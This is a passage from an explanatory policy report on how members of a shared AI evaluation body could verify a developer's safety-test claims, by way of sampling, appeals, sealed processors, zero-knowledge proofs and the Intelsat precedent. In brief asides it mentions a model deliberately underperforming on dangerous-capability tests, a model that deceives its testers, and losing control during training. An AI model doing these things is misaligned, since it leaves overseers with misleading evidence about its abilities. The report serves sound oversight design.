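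A has a good reason to hear first about a weakness that attackers could use. The body could tell every member at the same time that the test has ended and what the overall result was, but withhold the dangerous details from the others for a fixed period while A repairs the model. If A's staff helped run the test, they will already have seen the results. The body probably cannot prevent that, but it can forbid A from making public claims about the test before the other members have the report.

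Members then need time to object. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the company under evaluation a defined opportunity to dispute findings and correct faults. In a shared body, members who think a finding is too favourable would need the same opportunity.

How the body counts the days matters as much as how many it allows. Suppose members have 14 days to object, C asks for the missing logs on day 1, and A supplies them on day 13. C can still object but has almost no time to examine the logs. The body could instead start the period only when every member has the full record, and pause it while A has a request to answer. If A never answered, the claim would remain unaccepted. To stop B from delaying a competitor's model with vague complaints, the body could require each objection to identify a particular record and explain what is wrong with it, much as MLPerf does.

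### Who can demand a repeat?

Anti-doping rules give athletes the right to a second analysis. Officials divide a urine sample between two bottles, and if the first tests positive, the athlete can ask the laboratory to test the second. The athlete does not have to show that the laboratory made a mistake. A similar right would help C, which may have no grounds for suspicion because it has seen only A's report.

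Kalkar and colleagues propose paying for the repeat from a protected reserve, and neither the companies that fund it nor the original evaluators could veto its use. The fund would release the money under conditions published in advance. If those conditions require strong evidence of an error, C could again need the results of the repeat to justify asking for it. Allowing a small number of repeats without a stated reason would avoid this.

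A test can be repeated only if enough of the original is preserved. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wants evaluators to disclose enough for others to replicate an evaluation or its methods where feasible. A would also have to keep the tested version of its model running for as long as members could demand a repeat.

### How much can a small sample reveal?

Members can save money by repeating only part of a test. Suppose that A holds 20 test records and has misreported 3 of them, for example by recording a refusal when the model in fact helped with a dangerous request. The other members re-run 5 records chosen at random. The chance that they pick at least one of the 3 is

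P = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n),

where N is the number of records, m the number A misreported, n the number the members re-run, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 records from 20, and 6,188 of them contain only accurate records. The chance of catching A is therefore 1 − 6,188/15,504, or about 60%. If the members re-run 10 records, it is 1 − 19,448/184,756, or about 89%.

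This works only if A does not choose the sample. A knows which 17 records are accurate, so it could offer any 5 of them, and the chance of finding a false one would fall from 60% to zero. Those five records might reassure the members, although a dishonest host could always have produced them. A must also hand over all 20 records before the draw, so that it cannot correct a false record after learning which ones will be checked.

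A's computer should not make the draw either. Each member could instead write down a number from 0 to 19 and seal it. They would then open the numbers together, add them up, divide the total by 20 and use the remainder to pick a record, repeating the process until they had five different records. The result is random as long as at least one member chooses its numbers at random and nobody sees them beforehand.

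| Records the members re-run, out of 20 | If A misreported 1 | If A misreported 3 | If A misreported 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 60% | 87% |
| 10 | 50% | 89% | 99% |
| 15 | 75% | 99% | 100% |

A small sample usually reveals widespread misreporting but often misses a single false record, which in a safety test may be the one that matters. If the members can tell which records would change their decision, they should re-run all of those and draw the rest of the sample at random.

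A larger file does not need a proportionally larger sample. If A held 200 records and had misreported 30, the same share as before, re-running 5 would catch at least one misreported record about 56% of the time, and re-running 10 would do so about 81% of the time. C could therefore check a very large test with only a few specialists.

The calculation assumes that a re-run always exposes a false record. But AI models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a model that helped with a dangerous request once may refuse the next time. If each re-run of a false record exposes it only 80% of the time, the chance of catching A with a sample of 5 falls from 60% to about 50%. An honest host could also be accused because its model answered differently in the re-run. Running each sampled prompt several times would reduce both errors but require more computing.

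Sampling from the file also can't reveal a run that A left out. If A made 25 runs and submitted the best 20, all 20 records could be accurate and the report still misleading. The members should draw their sample from the register, which lists the runs A planned, not from a list A makes afterwards.

### At the decision: dissent, answers and appeals

A member that loses a vote should be able to attach its reasons to the decision. Air-accident investigations work roughly this way, since states that take part can have their comments attached to the final report. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly keep unresolved disputes visible in the record of an evaluation. The dissent may persuade nobody at the time, but if the model later causes harm, others can see who predicted it and on what evidence. Members that expect this may read the report more carefully before they vote.

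A body can defeat the right to dissent by putting the dissent where few people will read it. A government minister may read in a one-page summary that the model passed and never reach C's objection in an annex. The summary should at least mention that a member disagreed and why. However, a member could use dissent to embarrass a rival, and regular public disagreement might make the body look less reliable than it is.

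If the majority must give reasons when it answers an objection, it has to deal with the objection. Suppose C objects that A tested the model only in English. If the majority replied only that "the members considered all comments", C would not learn whether anyone had tested other languages. In a useful answer, the majority would state whether anyone did, what they found and, if nobody did, why the members approved the model anyway. C could then challenge a specific reason. Writing such answers takes time, so a body that received hundreds of objections would have to group similar ones.

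In an appeal, someone who did not make the original decision reviews it. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitration authority make binding decisions in disputes about access to information, and that a panel of evaluators who took no part in the original test review disputed technical findings. The protected reserve would pay for the panel, so that complainants who could not afford a review could still get one. Kalkar and colleagues borrow the idea of the panel from British financial regulation, where the regulator can order an expert review of a firm at the firm's expense.

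One member can disable an appeal system without abolishing it, as the United States did at the World Trade Organization. It blocked the appointment of new judges to the appeals body, and in December 2019 too few remained to hear a case. A government that lost a dispute could then keep the decision from taking legal effect by appealing to a body that was unable to rule. In a shared AI body, one member should not be able to block appointments to the panel, and existing panel members could stay on until their successors arrive.

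The body also has to decide what happens while an appeal is pending. If A can release the model on the day of the vote and an appeal takes a month, C may win after millions of people have used it. If every appeal stops the release, B can gain a month for its own product by filing one. The body would limit both problems by making a preliminary ruling, within a few days, on whether C's objection would change the decision if it proved correct.

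### Independent verification organisations

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues combined several of these rules in their design for licensed independent verification organisations. The evaluator works out what information it needs, and an oversight body checks that the request is proportionate. A company that objects must offer an alternative. If the two cannot agree, the arbitration authority decides. The European Union's Digital Services Act has a similar procedure for researchers who want data from large online platforms.

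This would help with the circular refusals in the lawsuits over AI, because an evaluator would have to show only that the information is relevant to its question, not that the company has done something wrong. If the company still does not provide the information, the evaluator can report that it has insufficient evidence, so the company cannot pass by withholding records. Any consequences for the company depend on how regulators or customers respond to that finding.

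Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent tests. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published it in December 2025. According to Kalkar and colleagues, AEF-1 bars people from evaluating a company in which they or their immediate family hold shares. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, explains how it applies the rules. It asks for a version of the model without safety filters, to find out what the model could do if someone got around them. It never accepts payment that depends on the result. Developers may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to hide unfavourable findings, and it discloses whether any removal affects its conclusions.

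AEF-1 is weak because developers do not have to comply with it. If SecureBio gets too little access or time, it can say so in its report or decline the work. OpenAI gave it less time than agreed for GPT-6 Astra. A shared body could make the standard's conditions compulsory for its members, so that a developer who gave an evaluator too little access or time would be breaking the body's rules.

### Who pays the evaluator?

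An evaluator that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. As a result, many securities containing risky mortgages received top ratings.

Their remedy is a compulsory fund. Companies would pay fees based on the expected amount of work, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. An allocation committee with fixed terms would oversee the assignments. Payment would depend on completing agreed steps, and an evaluator would get no more for finding a fault than for finding none. Besides core evaluations and the protected reserve, the fund would pay for training, public reports and its own administration.

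The fund can be independent only if contributions are compulsory. Meta pays for the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through a trust it cannot revoke. The trust started with $130 million for six years, but the board still needs Meta to top it up. If A voluntarily provided most of a shared body's money, it could likewise weaken the evaluators by letting the fund run down, even if it never chose an evaluator.

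The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, as would a regulator or court if action were needed. Panels would receive the parts relevant to their dispute, and standards bodies would receive combined results without company names. The public would receive a statement of what the evaluator tested, the result and its limits.

A shared body could not copy these levels unchanged. If C, D and E counted as members of the public, they would learn the result but not the evidence behind it. Each would need at least the right to send a cleared expert to read the full report, or joint control of an evaluator who had read it.

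Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions in their design do not yet exist, and that nobody has established how much protection company secrets need. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they may have an interest in greater demand for evaluators. Their argument for separating who pays evaluators from who chooses them does not depend on that interest, but their estimate of how many new institutions are needed deserves some caution.

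### What the laws require so far

American states have begun to pass laws on outside checks, but only Illinois has made them compulsory for developers.

| Law | Status by 1 December 2026 | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Became law in September 2026 | The state can designate verification organisations, but no developer has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Became law in September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
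| Connecticut HB 5222 | Became law in May 2026 | The state can select up to five verification organisations for a voluntary pilot |
| Illinois SB 315 | Became law in July 2026 | Large frontier developers must undergo yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | In Congress since July 2026, not yet passed | The largest frontier developers would undergo assessments every six months by organisations with a federal licence |

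California's designation could help customers recognise a competent evaluator, but a developer that expects a bad result can avoid evaluation. In Connecticut, a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This incentive may attract careful companies, but it also makes a lenient evaluator more valuable.

The Illinois law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These developers must commission the audits and publish summaries. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies, but because the developer commissions the audit, the law does not separate the choice of auditor from payment as fully as a pooled fund would. The summaries will not give other governments the records they would need to dispute an audit's conclusions.

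Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates the federal bill, H.R. 9925, to 23 July. Kalkar and colleagues call it the FRONTIER AI Act. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the verification model, praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers and letting the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves unreliable. Fathom also wants the government to have more power to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Competition could improve verification methods, but if developers choose their verifiers, it could also recreate the problem with credit ratings.

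OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But the bill's future is uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The new version would override only less strict state laws, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and if the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

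A separate plan from Senator Maria Cantwell would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. It also calls for common safety standards and ways of sharing information with American allies. The plan might eventually help members like C, but it is a framework, not a bill that Congress can vote on.

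### Equal rights for members with unequal staff

Members need specialists to use any of these rights. Without them, E would not know which repeat to ask for. Kalkar and colleagues note that few people are qualified to evaluate AI, so money alone may not solve this quickly.

The body could employ a shared technical staff or give its weaker members grants to hire their own. Suppose it can pay for 12 specialists and a thorough test takes eight. A shared staff could run the test. If the body instead gave C and E grants for six specialists each, E still couldn't run it, and C could only because it already has two. Shared staff can also use one secure site and one set of computers, while grants would pay for the same equipment twice.

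However, every member that relies on the shared staff also inherits its mistakes. Suppose the team of 12 would miss a certain flaw 20% of the time, while a team of six, running a more limited test, would miss it 40% of the time. If two teams of six worked independently, both would miss it only 16% of the time, so the grants would protect the body slightly better. If they had the same methods and blind spots, both could miss it up to 40% of the time, and the shared staff would be clearly better. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call diversity and redundancy the two most powerful tools for making evaluations reliable while the science is immature.

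A host could try to influence shared staff by offering them well-paid jobs, and a single success would affect everyone who relies on that staff. Grants spread that risk, but E's government might spend the money on something else, or lose its new specialists to A's companies once they had enough experience.

For most bodies, a shared staff is probably the better first investment, because a member with three or four specialists cannot run a demanding test anyway. But the staff should have to work on any member's questions, even those A considers unimportant. Otherwise D, which knows what to ask, would get most of their time. The body could reserve an equal number of hours for each member and let E transfer its hours to C if they share a concern.

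Small grants would still be worthwhile alongside the shared staff. E could not repeat A's test with only one or two experts of its own, but they could understand the staff's answer, notice that nobody had tested the model in E's main language and draft an objection. E could also send one of them to the joint team. The fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose could pay for these experts, since its training account would support training and new evaluators. The grants should last several years, because a specialist whose post ends after twelve months may leave before the first disputed test.

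## Can a claim be checked without revealing secrets?

Members can already confirm a small model's score on a particular test without seeing the model or the test questions. No method yet does this both efficiently and securely for the largest models, and none can show that the test was good.

### Why members keep secrets

A has several reasons not to hand over its model. Anyone who copies the weights can use the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count weights and algorithms among the industry's most sensitive information, because they give their owner an immediate economic advantage and perhaps a strategic one later. They consider the location of data centres less sensitive. A's records may also contain trade secrets, such as how it trained the model, and personal data about people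 in its training set.

The other members have secrets too, such as test questions that could help an attacker or let A train its model to pass.

Competition law can also limit what members share. If A and B sell competing models, they may be breaking the law by telling each other about future products or release dates, because rivals can use this information to coordinate. National security limits sharing even between friendly governments. If A's government uses A's model for intelligence work, an adversary learns what the model cannot do from a published failure on a hacking test.

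### The transparency trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argued that governments seldom agree to limit their weapons because inspections that reveal enough to detect cheating may also make the inspected state easier to attack. If every inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would reveal more than the inspected state can accept, the two sides cannot make an agreement.

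The same problem could arise in a safety test. Suppose the other members want to read at least 60 of A's 100 test transcripts, but A believes that showing more than 40 would expose its trade secrets, so no number is acceptable to everyone. Both limits depend on how the members check. If a program that everyone trusts reads all 100 transcripts on A's premises and reports only the number of failures, the members can check the whole record without A revealing anything beyond that number.

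Harack and colleagues call the trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements, but they also believe that states can check computations in ways that protect everyone's secrets. One reason is that the result of a check can contain far less information than the material checked. A pass or fail is one bit, while the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 128 billion bits. Even a thousand such results could not contain a useful copy of the model. A single bit can still be sensitive, though, if members learn from it that A's model can help someone make a nerve agent.

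### Fixing the evidence in advance

The simplest tool is a cryptographic commitment, a short code published in advance that lets others confirm later that a file was not changed. A puts its model file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code, typically 64 characters long. Changing one weight produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. Before the test, A publishes the code for its model and C publishes the code for its questions. Anyone who later gets access to either file can recompute its code and check whether A swapped the model after the test or C rewrote its questions after seeing the answers.

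A can also commit to many records at once and reveal only a few of them. It computes a code for each record, joins the codes in pairs, computes a code for each pair, and repeats this until one code remains. To prove later that a record was among 1,024 in the set, A reveals that record and ten of the codes. If members want to re-run a random sample of A's records, A could give them the final code before the draw and then show them only the records they drew.

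A commitment to a short message can reveal the message. If A commits to a score between 0 and 100, the others can compute the codes for all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. A can prevent this by attaching a long random number to the score before computing the code. Members who seal numbers to draw a sample need to do the same.

An ordinary computer can make a commitment to most model files in seconds or minutes, but the commitment proves only that the file has stayed the same. The others still have to trust that A committed to the right model and, unless someone runs the test again on the file, that A reported the true score.

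### Testing inside a sealed processor

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that runs a program and issues signed proof of which program ran. It encrypts its memory so that even the owner of the computer cannot read or alter what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run AI tests in one. In the five-member body, it would work as follows:

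1. C writes the test and agrees it with the secretariat. The program that will load the files and run the test is public.
2. The sealed processor starts up and issues an encryption key, together with a signed statement of which program it has loaded. A and C check the signature and compare the program with the public version.
3. A encrypts its model and C encrypts its test so that only the sealed processor can open them. Neither sees the other's file.
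4. The processor computes a code for each file, runs the test and produces one overall result.
5. It signs a statement linking the codes to the result. The statement goes into a public log, where D and E can check it.

If the hardware works as intended, the members know that this test gave this result on this model. The method also works for claims by weaker members. If C finds a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, the sealed processor could confirm that it works without showing the prompt to B, D and E, although A would still need to see it to fix the problem.

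Schnabl and colleagues tested their design on Llama 3.1 8B, using Amazon's sealed processors and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The table compares the sealed test with two unsealed ones. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed, four ordinary processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
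| Unsealed, four ordinary processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Unsealed, graphics processor | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Sealing slowed the test by only about 10%, but roughly doubled the cost because it required renting a larger machine. Most of the delay came from using ordinary processors instead of the graphics processors that usually run AI models. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the sealed test and eight minutes on the graphics processor. The sealed test cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which is the ratio for the unsealed cores. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a finished version on a suitable graphics processor could reduce the overhead to about five times.

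The model was compressed to four bits per weight to fit into the sealed memory, which probably explains part of the gap between 51.4% and 58.9%. The method can prove that A made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the compressed model could look safer than the one A intends to release.

The members also have to trust the processor's manufacturer, because its key authenticates every result. Researchers have found ways to attack several such processors, and Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat the current ones. Running the test on processors from several manufacturers would let each member rely on the manufacturer it trusts. But this would increase the risk to A, since a flaw in any of the processors could expose its weights.

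According to Baker and colleagues, the UK government's AI Security Institute has tried the technology despite these doubts, in a pilot for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With one, the members would no longer have to trust a chip manufacturer. A would run the test on its own computers and attach to the score a proof that anyone could check. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main steps. A rewrites the model's calculations as equations in whole numbers and commits to the weights and every intermediate value. Whoever checks the proof then issues random challenges, which A can answer consistently only if the equations hold.

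Most of a language model's computation is very long sums, and a procedure called sumcheck can verify a sum without adding up all its terms. For example, let f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 2, 3 and 6, so A claims a total of 11.

- A adds up the terms over y and sends B the result, s(x) = 5x + 3.
- B checks that s(0) + s(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
- B picks a random number, say 4, and works out that s(4) = 23.
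- A now has to show that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) is also 23. It is, because 8 + 15 = 23.

If A had falsely claimed a total of 12, it would have needed to send a different straight line to pass B's first check. Two different lines share at most one point, so if B picks its number from billions of possibilities, it will almost certainly catch A. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In a full zero-knowledge system, A also disguises its messages so that B learns only that the total is correct.

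To prove a test score, A has to prove that the model gave each answer and that the marking is correct. The marking is easy to prove in a multiple-choice test. If another AI model does the marking, A has to prove that model's calculations as well.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. The table includes results that Xia and colleagues collected from other developers, whose hardware and settings differed too much for an exact comparison. The second row comes from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a system for proving how well a model performs on inputs that an auditor chooses. That is close to what the other members want to know about A's model.

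| System | Size of model | Reported time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for a prompt of 2,048 tokens |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |
| DeepProve | 270 million | Up to 86 tokens per minute |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second, according to the company's own blog |

The 131 seconds for zkLLMPoT does not include committing to the weights, which took about 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or roughly half an hour for the largest model. A developer can generally reuse that commitment for later proofs. Attestable's figure would be a large advance, but the company has not published it in a peer-reviewed paper.

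Suppose A's model has 13 billion parameters and its test has 500 multiple-choice questions, each with a prompt of 2,048 tokens. At the speed reported for zkLLM, the proofs would take one graphics processor about four and a half days. That may be acceptable for a test that decides whether A can release its model. Longer answers would take more time, as would larger models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 31 times as many parameters.

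Independent measurements can also be less favourable than developers' own. Xia and colleagues ran a public version of zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters and estimated that a full proof for 2,048 tokens would take about 25 minutes, almost twice as long as the developers reported for a larger model. They used different hardware and a modified version of the program, so this was not an exact repeat of the developers' test. For a single layer of the model, producing the proof took 249 times as long as the calculation. They could not get DeepProve to run a 7-billion-parameter model.

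Checking a proof is much faster than producing it. Checking usually takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds, so E could check A's score without owning powerful computers.

The members still have to trust the mathematical assumptions and the software. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues modified, a proof could pass even if someone had altered the weights, because the code did not tie them to the claim. Xia and colleagues also cite research showing that a company can choose weights that make a large model do little more than a small one would, and still produce a valid proof. A proof that A ran its calculations correctly is therefore not evidence that A ran its most capable model.

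### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Members could accept a small chance of missing an error in exchange for much faster proofs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose that a company commit to all the intermediate values in a model's calculation and then reveal a few of them. The checker picks a random value in the output, confirms that it follows from the values feeding into it, then picks one of those at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input. In experiments that included Llama 2 7B, this cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds.

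Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking values at random points throughout the model. But when someone substitutes a different model, the discrepancies usually appear only in the later layers, so a random check often misses them. Their method avoids this problem by following a path back from the output. It detected models that behaved very differently from the promised one, and it withstood the kinds of forgery they tried. It offers no guarantee against a small change or a cleverer forgery. It also reveals some of the model's internal values, so A might refuse to use it without further protection.

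They describe another option for when two parties can run the same model and at least one of them is honest. If A and D get different answers, they compare their calculations at the halfway point. The error is in the second half if the calculations match there, and in the first half if they don't. By repeatedly halving the section that contains the error, A and D can find the disputed step among a billion in about 30 rounds, and C only has to check that step. But A would first have to let D run its model, which A may be unwilling to do.

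A could also commit to its calculations as it runs them and prove only the ones that other members later select. Xia and colleagues describe a similar system, in which sealed processors repeat randomly chosen parts of the work a company does to adapt a model to new data. The system added 11–36% to training time and, for a model with 14 billion parameters, had to store 179–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. A body could use the same approach for safety tests, where proving every calculation might take too much computation.

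### Who can trust the equipment?

Both sides have reason to distrust the machine that runs a confidential test. A has to be sure that it will not leak A's weights, and the other members that it will not report a pass regardless of what the model does. If A supplies the machine, the others may suspect tampering, and if C supplies it, A may fear a hidden transmitter. Buying it from an outside company does not solve the problem if some members distrust that company or its government.

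Baker and colleagues explain how the software could protect both sides. A and C would read its code before handing over their files. The software could let C's test query the model without reading individual weights, and could limit the output to a pass or a fail. A could ask to see more of C's questions to check that they don't extract secrets, but seeing them would also make it easier for A to prepare its model.

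Hardware is harder to inspect, because a modern AI chip contains billions of tiny components. One remedy is for engineers from both sides to design a device together, watch each other build it and close it with both sides' seals. British and Norwegian researchers jointly developed a prototype for checking nuclear warheads in much the same way. This works best for simple devices, which cannot run a large AI model, so the two sides might jointly build only a gate that controls what information leaves a room of ordinary AI chips. Baker and colleagues similarly describe computing clusters that can take in a lot of information but release very little.

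A second remedy is random selection. Suppose the members build ten identical gates, draw one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If A has tampered with one gate, it benefits only if the draw picks that one, which happens 10% of the time. If A has tampered with two or more, at least one will be among the nine taken apart. With 50 gates, A's best chance falls to 2%. The same procedure protects A against tampering by C. The members have to take the gates apart before the test, because A will not let anyone examine a device that has handled its weights.

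Random selection helps only if an expert who takes a device apart can recognise tampering. It also doesn't protect against a mistake in the shared design, which would be present in all ten gates. Using it on the AI chips themselves would be expensive, since each can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

### What is feasible now?

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected basic versions of sealed testing to become available soon. They doubted that existing AI chips could resist an attack by a well-resourced government, and thought most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. But they argued that physical access can often make up for missing technology. In A's case, members could send people to watch A load the model and run the test. This needs no new equipment, but A would have to trust the visitors. Scher and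 Thiergart also thought engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews. They think states could use whistleblower programmes and staff interviews with little preparation, but that methods relying on chips or attached devices could probably be circumvented until researchers solve several technical problems. However, they consider how to verify that nobody is breaking a rule anywhere, which includes searching for secret data centres. A's claim that its model passed a test is much narrower, and members can check it without showing that A has no other models.

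Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about the next few years. They judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources. They expect that verifying rules on data centres will take about five years of work, and propose special-purpose checking equipment on site and a separate data centre, verified by all sides, that can process secret information. They expect verification of rules on AI weapons to remain limited even after five years. The three reports are not fully independent, because Scher and Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, also worked on the report by Harack and colleagues.

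*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a more recent assessment of 20 methods for overseeing AI models in use, suggests that companies have been slow to adopt the available tools. It estimates that sealed processing is two to three years from wide use and zero-knowledge proofs five to ten. Ansari attributes the delay in sealed processing to companies' product decisions, since the technology already exists. None of the providers surveyed cryptographically signs evaluation results. The ratings are one researcher's judgment, although a second person re-rated seven of the methods, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

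Ansari also concludes that none of the methods is adequate against a capable government that runs the AI system and wants to deceive. The methods' usefulness therefore depends on who the members are. Allied institutes that mainly worry about mistakes and selective reporting could benefit from today's sealed processors. Rival governments would probably need jointly built equipment and on-site inspectors.

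### What a verified score leaves open

At most, these methods can show that a stated test gave a stated result on a stated model. Even a flawless proof that A's model passed an easy test is very weak evidence of safety. Scher and Thiergart warn that members may be unable to verify many important properties of AI systems even with secure equipment, because the science of evaluation is at an early stage. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, and the sealed processor would then certify a misleading score.

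A could still run a test several times in secret and present only a signed pass. To prevent this, the processor itself could enter each test in the public log before the test starts.

Even a good test with every run disclosed does not show that A is using the tested model. A could have a safe model tested and then offer its customers a different one. To prevent this, Schnabl and colleagues would run the public service inside sealed processors too. The processor would not load a model whose code did not match the tested one, and it would sign each answer so users could check its source. This would take much more work than sealing one test. Every update would also change the code, so the processor would block each one until the members had tested or exempted it. A could also make the system more dangerous without changing the weights, for example by removing a filter or giving the model new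 tools, unless the commitment covered those changes as well.

E could check a signature or a proof as easily as D, but would still have to rely on D or the secretariat to read the test program and explain what the proven score means.

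## What could members check if the body itself built the AI?

Members would find claims hardest to check if the shared body built the AI itself, because the people running the project would be the first to learn what a model could do and might gain from keeping quiet about it. All five members would own the model, but someone has to manage the work, and the computers have to be on someone's territory. Suppose a company from A manages the project in A.

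The manager could have reasons to hide both bad and good news. If it reported that a model deceives its testers, the members might stop the work and cancel its contract. If it found that a model could do the work of hundreds of AI researchers, A might want to use that ability for a few months before the others knew. Under several proposals, nobody else would be allowed to build such a model, so the members would also have no competitor's model to compare it with.

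The danger can also begin long before release. Hastings-Woodhouse, who examined a possible project under the US government alone, points out that thieves could steal a model, or its developers could misuse it, while only the project's staff have access. Humans might also lose control of a sufficiently powerful model during training. She expects the technical staff to learn of such risks first. A member that can vote only on release may therefore vote too late to prevent the harm.

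### How Intelsat shared votes and data

The closest precedent may be Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the consortium's early history and draws lessons for AI.

In 1962, the United States created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the system with other countries. Communications carriers owned half the shares and the public owned the rest. The president appointed three of the 15 directors. Two years later, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat under interim agreements. A committee of members governed Intelsat, and COMSAT managed it. COMSAT also represented the United States on the committee, so the same company gave the technical advice and cast the largest vote on that advice.

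Votes depended on how much each country would use the system. The United States started with 60.1%, and its share could never fall below 50.5%, however many countries joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members. Since the others had 39.9% at the start, any group with more than 27.4% could block such a decision. The Europeans had about 31%, so together they could block one. But for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so with their support the United States could then go ahead without any European votes.

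Members also had free access to all of Intelsat's inventions, technical data and information. But American export rules made it hard for Intelsat itself to get technical information about military satellites.

The United States had obtained these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. In the talks that began in 1969, it wanted to keep COMSAT as manager "at least for the present", according to *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a paper on the American position. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited the United States to 40% of the votes and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, with a transition until 1979. They also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, and allowed members to set up separate regional systems.

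### Could members judge COMSAT's advice?

Forethought's history leaves open whether the other members could use the technical data to judge COMSAT's advice independently. They had some of the necessary expertise, since European governments ran a joint space research organisation. But no European country had its own communications satellite until 1974. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised their technology was not good enough. They also had no part in the first big choice, because COMSAT ordered the first satellite before they signed.

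COMSAT also tested the satellites. After NASA launched a satellite, COMSAT decided when to fire the motor that put it into its final orbit and checked it extensively before it entered service (COMSAT, 1971). It relied on readings from tracking stations around the world. *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) mentions that some of these were in Italy and Australia. Staff there may have seen the raw readings, but they would have needed experience with similar satellites to dispute COMSAT's interpretation.

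Members made most decisions unanimously, but the votes alone cannot show whether they had examined COMSAT's advice and agreed with it or had no basis for objecting.

Countries did have one check on COMSAT. They could own and operate their own ground stations, so if a satellite carried fewer calls than COMSAT had promised, they would find out by using it. Members of an AI project might lack a similar check, because an AI model can work well every day and still be dangerous.

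### The AI proposals compared

William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) adapts Intelsat's rules to AI. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and would ban the largest training runs elsewhere. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

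Hausenloy and colleagues propose a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would do all its advanced research in one of the world's most secure facilities. They criticise today's private development as "highly informationally asymmetric", but most of MAGIC's members would not see its internal research either. Even researchers from member countries would see results only after vetting.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo by 29 authors from many institutions, proposes a partnership of middle powers without the United States or China. The partnership would have a few core facilities, and its appointed leaders could act without waiting for consensus.

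*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition to halt dangerous AI development, not to carry it out jointly. The draft, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, is included here because it is the most specific about what inspectors would see. Countries could still train smaller models, but above a certain size they would first have to show a technical body all their code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training run in writing.

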